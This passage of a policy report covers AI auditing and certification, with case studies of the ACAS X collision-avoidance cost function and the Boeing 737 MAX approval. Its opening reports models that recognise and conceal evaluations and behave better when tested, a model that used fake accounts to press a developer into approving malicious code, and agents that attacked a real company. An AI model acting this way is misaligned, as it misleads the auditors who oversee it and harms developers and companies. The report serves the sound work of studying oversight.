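Even a reviewer with full access has to rely on tests of how the models behave, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

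Tests can provide much weaker evidence when a model recognises them. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If it treats them all as real work, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in situations like those tested. But if it recognises 800 of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 200 are evidence of how it acts when it thinks the situation is real. From those 200, the auditor can only say with the same confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. Adding more tests of the same kind would improve the evidence slowly, since the model would recognise four out of every five.

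This is a worst case, because a model can suspect that it is in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, researchers can alter a model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it had the opposite effect. Suspicion therefore does improve the results for at least some models.

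A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, so auditors can't rely on discarding the tests in which it voices suspicion. IAPS notes that Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be even better at concealing what they know about a test.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by AISI, a government body, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. A certifier would have to settle that question before treating the improvement as progress. In its August report, Anthropic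 lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

A reviewer can get around this by studying what models do in real use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were taking a hacking test, but they attacked a real company. The investigators read records of their actions instead of staging a new scenario. Such evidence only becomes available after something has gone wrong.

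### Four levels of assurance

Because reviews differ so much in access, readers need to know how much confidence each one deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Under this proposal, auditors at higher levels should get more access to sources such as model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

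| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
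| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors know enough to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The August investigation belongs at about AAL-1. Raw reasoning is unusually good evidence, but OpenAI selected the period and the questions, and the investigators did not assess the company as a whole. The October review is probably below AAL-1, because the reviewers read one company document and tested nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went further than either, since the companies provided internal models and raw reasoning. Access during the eleven weeks at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2, although the subject was narrow.

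None of these reviews could have ruled out that a company was hiding something, which matters most for the October review. The teams in Anthropic's blind auditing experiment could check their answers against an objective that the researchers had planted, but nobody has a known correct answer for a commercial model, and Jurkovic and colleagues had only the developer's description of the model.

Like a management-system certificate, even an AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company follows its own policy without showing whether the policy is any good.

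### Who should do the reviewing

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

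Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that every leading developer should give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, though the evaluators would have less authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The proposal would still give evaluators more access than METR had in August or October, because they would help to assess training processes as well as finished models. An outsider would need to examine the training process to check a reward design. Anthropic has committed to the proposal without waiting for its competitors.

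Some critics of the August investigation deny that it was independent at all. OpenAI set the terms, had the right to redact, supplied the computing power, and can decide whether to invite METR back. These critics would prefer investigators with a legal right of access, like those who examine air crashes.

METR is fairly independent of AI companies financially. Most of its income comes from donors, and it takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies for its research. Losing that would hurt, but METR could still pay its staff.

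Letting a company choose its reviewer is harder to defend. A company that dislikes one reviewer can choose another, and a reviewer who expects this has a reason to be lenient. METR does not seem to have been especially lenient so far. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and got much deeper access in August. But in all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also agreed that the risk was low, the conclusion the company wanted. Nobody knows what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use and the company could veto publication.

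The main argument for accepting these terms is that refusing them would usually leave outsiders uninformed. Without OpenAI's consent, nobody outside the company would have read the agents' reasoning. Anthropic has also given access to AISI, whose tests appear in the Opus 4.6 system card. But AISI gives money to METR, so the two are not entirely separate sources of scrutiny.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditors of any kind. Cotra took part in the August investigation but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. This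 would advance the science more than another confidential verdict, but it would not help with evidence that is dangerous to publish.

Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, propose making reviewers more accountable. Reviewers would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. California has enacted conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company accountants in the United States, that could revoke a reviewer's accreditation. METR has no such accreditation, and has said that it never meant to claim to audit companies or hold them to account. If its October judgement turns out to be wrong, it mainly risks its reputation.

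## ACAS X: how a cost function for avoiding mid-air collisions was approved

METR had to judge Anthropic against claims and thresholds that Anthropic itself had chosen. Aviation has a precedent for setting the standard with outsiders in ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its advice comes from a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Regulators, manufacturers and unions reviewed the behavior this function produced, then wrote the resulting logic into a public standard.

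ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which the United States required on large airliners after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems as the last layer of protection, most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Each system first points out the other aircraft to the pilots and, if the danger grows, issues an instruction about vertical speed, such as "Climb, climb". Designers try to keep these instructions rare because pilots who hear too many stop trusting them.

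### From rules to costs

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will soon pass too close. If so, it assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, picks the direction that gives more separation, and issues the gentlest instruction that provides enough of it. Many more rules handle noisy sensors and special cases, and engineers struggle to predict what changing one of them will do. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a single update with only a few changes took nearly six years.

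The rules also assumed that pilots would follow TCAS's instructions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew descended as TCAS instructed and the other ignored its instruction to climb and descended on an air traffic controller's orders. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the first crew, but its rules did not allow that.

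For ACAS X, the designers instead specified probabilities and costs and had a computer work out the advice from them. They used a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices under uncertainty. It specifies the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a cost for what happens. In ACAS X, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous alert, and the time left before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. The probabilities account for pilots who respond slowly and for unexpected movements by the other aircraft.

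The cost function assigns its largest cost to a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It assigns smaller costs to issuing an alert, strengthening it ("climb faster") and reversing it.

A simplified example shows what these costs do. Suppose that a near collision costs 1, an alert costs 0.01, and the system has one chance to act. Without an alert, the probability of a near collision is $p_0$; with one, it is $p_1$. The alert has the lower expected cost when

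$$0.01 + p_1 < p_0$$

so the system alerts when doing so cuts the risk by more than one percentage point. If an alert would cut the risk from 3% to 1.5%, the system issues it. If the designers double the cost of an alert to 0.02, the threshold doubles to two points, and the system stays silent in the same situation. Choosing the alert cost therefore means choosing how much danger to accept for a quieter cockpit.

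The real system can also wait, since it decides again every second. Dynamic programming takes this into account by starting at the moment of possible collision and working backwards. The cost $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is its immediate cost $c$ plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later step:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

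Suppose a near collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. Two aircraft are at the same altitude, and alerting now would leave a 0.5% risk of a near collision, for an expected cost of $0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015$. If the system waits, there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft drifts clear. In the remaining 20% of cases, the system has to alert later, which leaves a 4% risk and has an expected cost of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, so the system waits, although this raises the overall risk from 0.5% to 0.8%. If the alert cost were 0.002, the system would alert at once, because the expected cost would be 0.007 for alerting and 0.0084 for waiting.

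ACAS X delays some alerts when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay can reduce the number of alerts and also improve safety, because an early alert may send the pilot in the wrong direction.

In 2012 a desktop computer could do the whole calculation in about ten minutes. The result was a table of about 300 megabytes, carried on the aircraft, that lists the expected cost of every action in every state. Once a second, the system estimates how likely each possible state is, uses those likelihoods to average the costs of each action, and chooses the action with the lowest cost. It also adds some costs at this stage, for example to discourage instructions to descend near the ground, and a reviewer who saw only the costs used to compute the table would miss them.

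ACAS X's designers supplied the probabilities themselves, so unlike most of the systems in earlier sections, it does not learn by trial and error. But its behaviour depends on the designers' choice of costs in the same way.

### Nine versions in fifteen months

Holland and colleagues describe how a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory chose those costs. The team produced nine versions in fifteen months. After each one, it compared ACAS X with TCAS on measures of safety, disruption and acceptability to pilots, ranked the shortcomings, and changed the costs that seemed to cause them. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

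The team estimated safety by simulating millions of encounters from a statistical model built on nine months of American radar data. It estimated disruption by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters around busy airports in which TCAS had issued alerts. More than 80% of TCAS alerts there had come during normal operations, about half of them when aircraft were passing by sight with 500 feet of vertical separation.

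The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal in the same encounter infinite. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive ones that make a pilot climb or descend. The team raised the general alert cost and added a cost that grew with the difference between the instructed vertical speed and the current one.

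By the ninth version, the risk ratio had fallen to 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. This ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Disruptive alerts were 28% below the TCAS level, and instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude had gone from 54% above the TCAS level to 53% below it. The fall in total alerts is less certain, because the paper gives it as 59% in the abstract and 50% in the main text.

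ACAS X failed the match-or-beat rule on one measure. It strengthened its alerts 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the gentlest instruction that seems safe and becomes firmer if necessary. TCAS more often starts with a firm instruction and relaxes it later. The team's choice is reasonable, but it shows that even a simple rule for approving a cost function needs someone to judge the exceptions.

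A cost function cannot make up for situations that the designers leave out of the model. An earlier version of ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. Kochenderfer and colleagues say this was because they had not modelled such approaches, which bring aircraft close together but are rarely dangerous. The designers later made a separate table for parallel approaches.

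The 2013 safety result is also a poor guide to the system that the committees accepted. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a later version's probability of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower than that of TCAS, depending on the set of simulated encounters. The reduction was 20% on encounters from the American radar model, whereas Holland and colleagues had found 59%. The test conditions may have differed, so the smaller reduction does not prove that later changes to the costs made the system less safe. Even so, an approval should quote results for the exact version approved.

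### Whose preferences the costs express

Nobody can calculate the right penalty for an alert from radar data. According to Katz and colleagues, the balance between safety and disruption has to meet the needs of several parties, including the FAA (the American aviation regulator), Europe's air traffic research programme, potential vendors and pilots' associations.

The ACAS X team accounted for some of these preferences when choosing what to measure. It tracked reversals and altitude crossings because pilots had said during the development of TCAS that both were especially hard to trust. A group of experts from several organisations set targets for some measures and gave general advice on others, such as keeping reversals to a minimum. Pilots commented on alerts during test flights, and the team used a flight simulator to check whether the timing of alerts suited a working crew.

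Katz and colleagues also recommend preference elicitation, a more formal method that infers the weights from people's choices between possible designs. Suppose that, over the same period, design A would produce 10 near collisions and 2,000 alerts, and design B would produce 12 near collisions and 1,400 alerts. A pilot who prefers B would accept two more near collisions to avoid 600 alerts, and so considers one near collision less bad than 300 alerts. If the same pilot also prefers B to design C, which would produce 13 near collisions and 1,300 alerts, the pilot considers one near collision worse than 100 alerts. If the cost of a near collision is set at 1, the cost of an alert is then between 0.0033 and 0.01. Further questions would narrow the range.

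This makes the trade-off explicit, which would help an outside reviewer. But Katz and colleagues present elicitation as a tool for design teams, and the tuning that Holland and colleagues describe was less formal. Experts looked at results, named what they disliked, and asked for changes. If elicitation produced a value of 100 alerts from pilots and 1,000 from a regulator, someone would still have to choose between them.

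For ACAS X, the standards committees made that choice by consensus. Their members include regulators, aircraft and avionics makers, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, system designers, and airlines. Passengers are not on the list, but they share the pilots' interest in avoiding a collision, so their absence matters less than pedestrians' absence from a committee on self-driving cars would.

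### From committee to cockpit

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the standards. The design team regularly reported to their committees on the design and its safety and alert rates. Other groups tested the system independently, and the committees discussed those results too. According to Lee and colleagues, RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018.

The standard sets out the system's goals, the conditions in which it must work, and the required performance and tests. It also prescribes the logic, as code in the programming language Julia. A manufacturer therefore does not decide how heavily the cost function penalizes an alert. The manufacturer implements the published logic and looks up the numbers in the supplied table.

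This separates validation from verification. Once the committees have decided what the right system is, manufacturers and regulators only have to check that each unit does what the standard requires.

The FAA then issues a Technical Standard Order, which specifies how to build a compliant unit and may add to or amend the committees' standard. The order for the airliner version of ACAS X is TSO-C219, and European regulators issue an equivalent. The manufacturer must next show that the unit works safely once installed, and receives approval for a specific type of aircraft. Regulators also write procedures for pilots and controllers. Pilots must follow a collision alert even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and controllers must stop giving separation instructions to a crew that reports responding to an alert. Without such procedures, a collision like the one at Überlingen could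 still happen even with a well-chosen cost function.

Flight tests came before the standard. In two main series, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and let them check their simulations against real flights. The evidence on collision risk comes from simulation, because the test aircraft always stayed a safe distance apart and 279 encounters are far too few to measure a rare event. In a later trial, airline pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months to test whether the alerts were acceptable in ordinary traffic. As a result, the developers changed the logic for pointing out nearby traffic and adjusted the tracking of other aircraft.

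Reviewers can keep checking ACAS X in service because it broadcasts a message whenever it tells a pilot to manoeuvre. Regulators, airlines and researchers collect these messages and look for patterns that call for changes to the logic, procedures or training. Similar monitoring had already shown where TCAS alerted needlessly, and the ACAS X team used those records to set the costs in the cost function. Reward Reports proposes a similar loop but relies mainly on designers, rather than automatic broadcasts, to keep the record.

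### Testing the table

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used mathematical proof to look for cases in which the table gave bad advice. For each possible alert, they worked out the positions of the other aircraft for which following the alert was certain to prevent a near collision. They then checked a development version's table against these safe regions at all 648 billion combinations of values it covered, which took a computer cluster about eight days. They counted a counterexample when the table's choice was not provably safe but another alert was.

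The researchers first assumed that the pilot would follow one alert for the rest of the encounter, and found about 15 billion counterexamples among the 196 billion combinations with no earlier alert. Many of these were harmless because ACAS X would correct its advice a few seconds later. When the researchers allowed for a later correction, they found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples (at most 0.14%) among all 648 billion combinations, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot responded.

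In one case from the first test, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the other safely, but the table's advisory was not to climb. If the pilot had obeyed and received no further instruction, the two aircraft would have nearly collided. The ACAS X team had independently found the same fault in simulations and was already correcting it.

These counts do not measure how dangerous the system was. Many of the combinations would rarely occur in flight, and the proof assumed that the other aircraft flew straight and that ACAS X had exact data on that aircraft's position. Some counterexamples resulted from a deliberate choice by the designers to accept a little more risk in return for fewer alerts. A proof cannot separate mistakes from deliberate trade-offs, because the difference depends on how much risk people will accept.

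Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later dropped the assumption of straight flight in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). They let the other aircraft manoeuvre within limits and proved under which conditions the first aircraft always has a way to escape. They still consider it infeasible to verify ACAS X directly, because its table would produce at least half a trillion cases.

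Lee and colleagues instead searched for failures in simulation. The FAA gave them working prototypes whose internal state they could not see, and their algorithm searched for the most probable sequence of events that ended in a near collision. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These are not failure rates, because the algorithm was steering the aircraft towards near collisions. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X told all three to keep the same vertical speed. The developers knew of this problem and were working on it.

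Lee and colleagues also looked for cases in which only one of the two systems failed. Searching from 2,700 starting positions for each type of case, they found 28 paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 on which the reverse was true. Some of the 28 arose because ACAS X alerts later, which leaves less time if an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. They considered these cases extremely rare and treated them as a tradeoff for fewer unnecessary alerts. A rule that the new system must perform better than the old one on average allows for such cases.

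### Reconsidering alerts near the ground

The trade-off remained open after approval. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, which raised the question of whether its specification was right.

That specification includes a height below which the system gives no instruction to climb or descend, because an alert can distract a crew during landing. In cost-function terms, an alert below that height has infinite cost. The designers raised the limit after an early trial of TCAS in the 1980s.

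A group within the RTCA committee is now considering whether to lower the limit. In March, NASA researchers Rorie and Sadler presented preliminary evidence to the group in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (2026). In five online sessions, they took 12 airline and business-jet pilots through 11 scenarios and asked about lowering the limit from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. All 12 wanted the limits changed. Of the 11 who suggested a height for approaches, seven chose 500 feet. Suggestions for departures ranged from 200 to 900 feet.

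The study provides much better evidence of the benefits of low-altitude alerts than of their drawbacks. Every scenario involved a real threat, so the pilots never had to deal with an unnecessary alert while landing. Rorie and Sadler also warn that they had presented the exercise as a response to the Washington crash, that the pilots were not a representative sample, and that the scenarios did not run the ACAS X logic. The pilots gave their support only if false alarms would not rise much, and they asked for further study. To set the penalty for a low-altitude alert properly, the committee would need simulations of how many unnecessary alerts each limit would produce, and tests with crews who have to respond to them.

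### Certifying other learned systems in aviation

ACAS X was relatively easy to inspect because its logic is a table. Researchers have proposed neural networks for collision avoidance and for other tasks in aviation, such as directing traffic and planning maintenance. In early 2024, the European regulator's guidance on machine learning covered only systems that learn from labelled examples, and the regulator left reinforcement learning for later.

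*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) suggests how to fill the gap. It sorts systems into four levels by the harm a failure could do and the authority the system has. It sets requirements for the learning algorithm, the training environment, the aircraft or other agent that the system controls, its actions, its hazards, and later updates. At the strictest level, an applicant must train the system in the real environment or a very faithful simulation, and any change to the model requires a new certification.

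They set no requirement for the reward. Their checks on actions and hazards would catch a reward that led to forbidden manoeuvres or obviously dangerous states, but would be less likely to catch one that penalised alerts too heavily, because each decision to wait might look permissible by itself. The ACAS X team found its worst early faults by comparing whole patterns of the system's behaviour with those of TCAS and tracing the differences to particular terms in the cost function. A certification scheme could require a similar analysis from other applicants by asking them to list each term of the reward, the measure it is meant to influence, and the effect of changing its weight.

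### Conditions that general-purpose AI lacks

ACAS X has one narrow task and fewer than twenty possible outputs. A general-purpose language model can produce any text and, as an agent, almost any computer command, so nobody could list all the situations it could face and the actions it could take.

Everyone on the committees also agreed that near collisions and needless alerts were harms to reduce, and they only had to decide how to weigh one against the other. People agree about some harms from AI, such as help with building weapons, but much of a language model's reward concerns what makes an answer good, and even careful raters disagree about that.

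The committees could compare ACAS X with TCAS, so they did not need a theory of acceptable risk. TCAS had been in service for about two decades, and few people would object to a replacement that was safer and issued fewer alerts. AI developers can compare a new model with the last one, but no outside body approved the last one's objective. The comparison also doesn't help in judging abilities that the older model lacked.

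The comparison was meaningful because radar had recorded how aircraft behave near one another, and the laws of motion limit what they can do next. AI companies hold large records of how people use their models, but outsiders rarely see these records. As models gain new abilities, people also use them in new ways that the old records do not contain.

The FAA also paid for the design. Because every manufacturer would use the same logic, publishing it revealed no company's secrets. AI companies compete partly on how they train their models, and no regulator is paying for a reward design they could all use.

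A narrow part of a general-purpose system, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping to make biological weapons, might come closer to these conditions. The filter has one task and perhaps three actions: answer, refuse, or refer the request to a person. People widely agree on the harm, and as with ACAS X, the designer has to weigh missed dangers against false alarms. An outside committee could plausibly set that balance and publish it. Unlike ACAS X, however, the filter would face some users who study it in order to defeat it.

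### A regulator that sponsors the design

By sponsoring ACAS X, the FAA gave outsiders access to prototypes and data but compromised its own independence as the regulator. Katz and colleagues thank the FAA's programme manager for collision avoidance, who funded all four versions of ACAS X and led the effort to get it accepted by American and international authorities. An agency that has spent years and public money on a design has a reason to want it approved. The conflict of interest in the Boeing 737 MAX case was different, because there the FAA delegated certification work to the manufacturer.

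The reviewers were not fully separate from the designers either. Kochenderfer, who helped invent the system, also helped stress-test it and co-wrote the favourable 2025 review, which the FAA supported.

Several things partly made up for this. European bodies also had to agree to the standard. Unions could object on behalf of the people who would have to obey the alerts. The comparison with TCAS gave all sides the same figures to debate. Outside researchers published reports of faults in development versions.

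Responsibility for correcting mistakes is fairly clear. The manufacturer has to fix a unit that does not follow the standard, and the committees can revise the standard if it is at fault, as they may now do for alerts near the ground. It is less clear who should pay for a collision caused by a badly chosen cost. The manufacturer could point out that it built exactly what the standard prescribed, while the costs came from a federally funded laboratory and a consensus among dozens of organisations. Involving so many parties probably improved the choice of costs, but it also left no single party clearly responsible for that choice.

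## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Although the agency had put ACAS X through years of outside review, it left most of the checking of the MAX to Boeing employees.

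Like ACAS X, MCAS acted on numbers that its designers had chosen, although it did not learn from a reward. Certification was supposed to catch a bad choice, and two investigations explain why it did not. At the FAA's request, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined the approval and produced *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, uses harsher language but draws heavily on Boeing's internal documents.

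### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An American aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, selected employees of the manufacturer make many of those findings on the FAA's behalf. They stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

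The FAA delegates certification work because the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and because the agency has too few engineers to check everything itself. It has delegated this work for more than 50 years, and most other aviation authorities do the same. The FAA intended ODA for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety.

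Delegation went much further on the MAX. According to the House committee, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. JATR puts the initial share at about 40%, compared with the 32% implied by the committee's figures. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

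The delegates did not always feel free to act as regulators. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". Under Boeing's procedures, a delegate who had difficulty with a certification question was also supposed to try to solve it within the unit before involving the FAA's experts.

### A system that trusted one sensor

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Without a correction, the plane risked failing the FAA's handling requirements in tight, high-speed turns. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

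MCAS activated based partly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. That version compared two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. Boeing's engineers cited the tanker as a reason not to treat MCAS as new, although the airliner version lacked these protections.

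Calling MCAS a new function would also have been expensive. According to notes from a Boeing meeting in June 2013, emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name MCAS internally but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing later replied that the team had decided to keep the name, which was true of its internal use.

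The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments spread across several documents and groups of staff. It wrote 88 "issue papers" on matters in the MAX that needed special attention, but none specifically about MCAS. JATR believes that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

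Certification rules demand more reliability where a failure would do more harm. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as "minor", and at least one failure involving MCAS as "hazardous", for which the probability could be no higher than one in ten million. It reached that figure by multiplying the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range by the chance that the system would fail:

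$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

Without the first factor, $10^{-3}$, the system itself would have had to be a thousand times more reliable. JATR objected that this factor came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice. The House committee adds that Boeing's analysis did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

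Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with such an activation, assuming they would take one second to notice the problem and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move $0.27 \times 4 = 1.08$ degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do about it. JATR found no studies supporting the figure and some evidence against it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

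In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had picked up too much speed. Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it revised repeatedly between 2015 and 2018, but it never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

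The change made the assumption about how quickly pilots would react matter more. At 0.27 degrees per second, the old version reached its limit in 2.2 seconds, so a slow pilot faced a faster dive but no further movement of the stabiliser. The new version could keep moving for 9.3 seconds. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would face the full 2.5 degrees, instead of the 1.08 degrees reached after four seconds, and two full uncorrected movements would add up to 5 degrees.

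Boeing's main safety assessment of MCAS covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed settings. Boeing did not update the assessment when Revision D added the low-speed settings, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. JATR found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that adding low speeds required no new assessment because high speed was the critical case. It also considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it assumed that the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

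About three hours after the managers' meeting began, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been redesigned, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew. Without knowing about the redesign, the FAA board that judged training needs could not properly assess what pilots should learn about MCAS.

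Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the expanded range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version during flight tests. Both claims may be true, but Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the change. The FAA at first kept control of the safety documents that covered MCAS, then handed their approval to Boeing's unit in the last months before certification. In January 2017 the FAA rejected one of these documents because of errors and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version.

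### Three crews and one assumption

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches. The next day's crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft hit the sea. The Ethiopian flight crashed after four.

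The pilots on all three flights faced several alarms at once, because the faulty sensor also affected the displays for speed and altitude. None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for multiple alarms.

Mistakes in maintenance and record-keeping contributed to the Lion Air crash, but an aircraft should be able to survive a faulty sensor and an incomplete logbook.

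### Who answered for the deaths

Boeing has paid heavily but has not faced a criminal trial. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, with $500 million for the crash victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Wicho (2025) reports in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge dismissed the case that November despite disagreeing with the decision to drop it. Wicho thinks Boeing has probably avoided a trial for good.

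Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims. It accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so juries in the remaining cases decide only how much it should pay. On 12 August 2026, an American jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish engineer who worked for the United Nations, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026).

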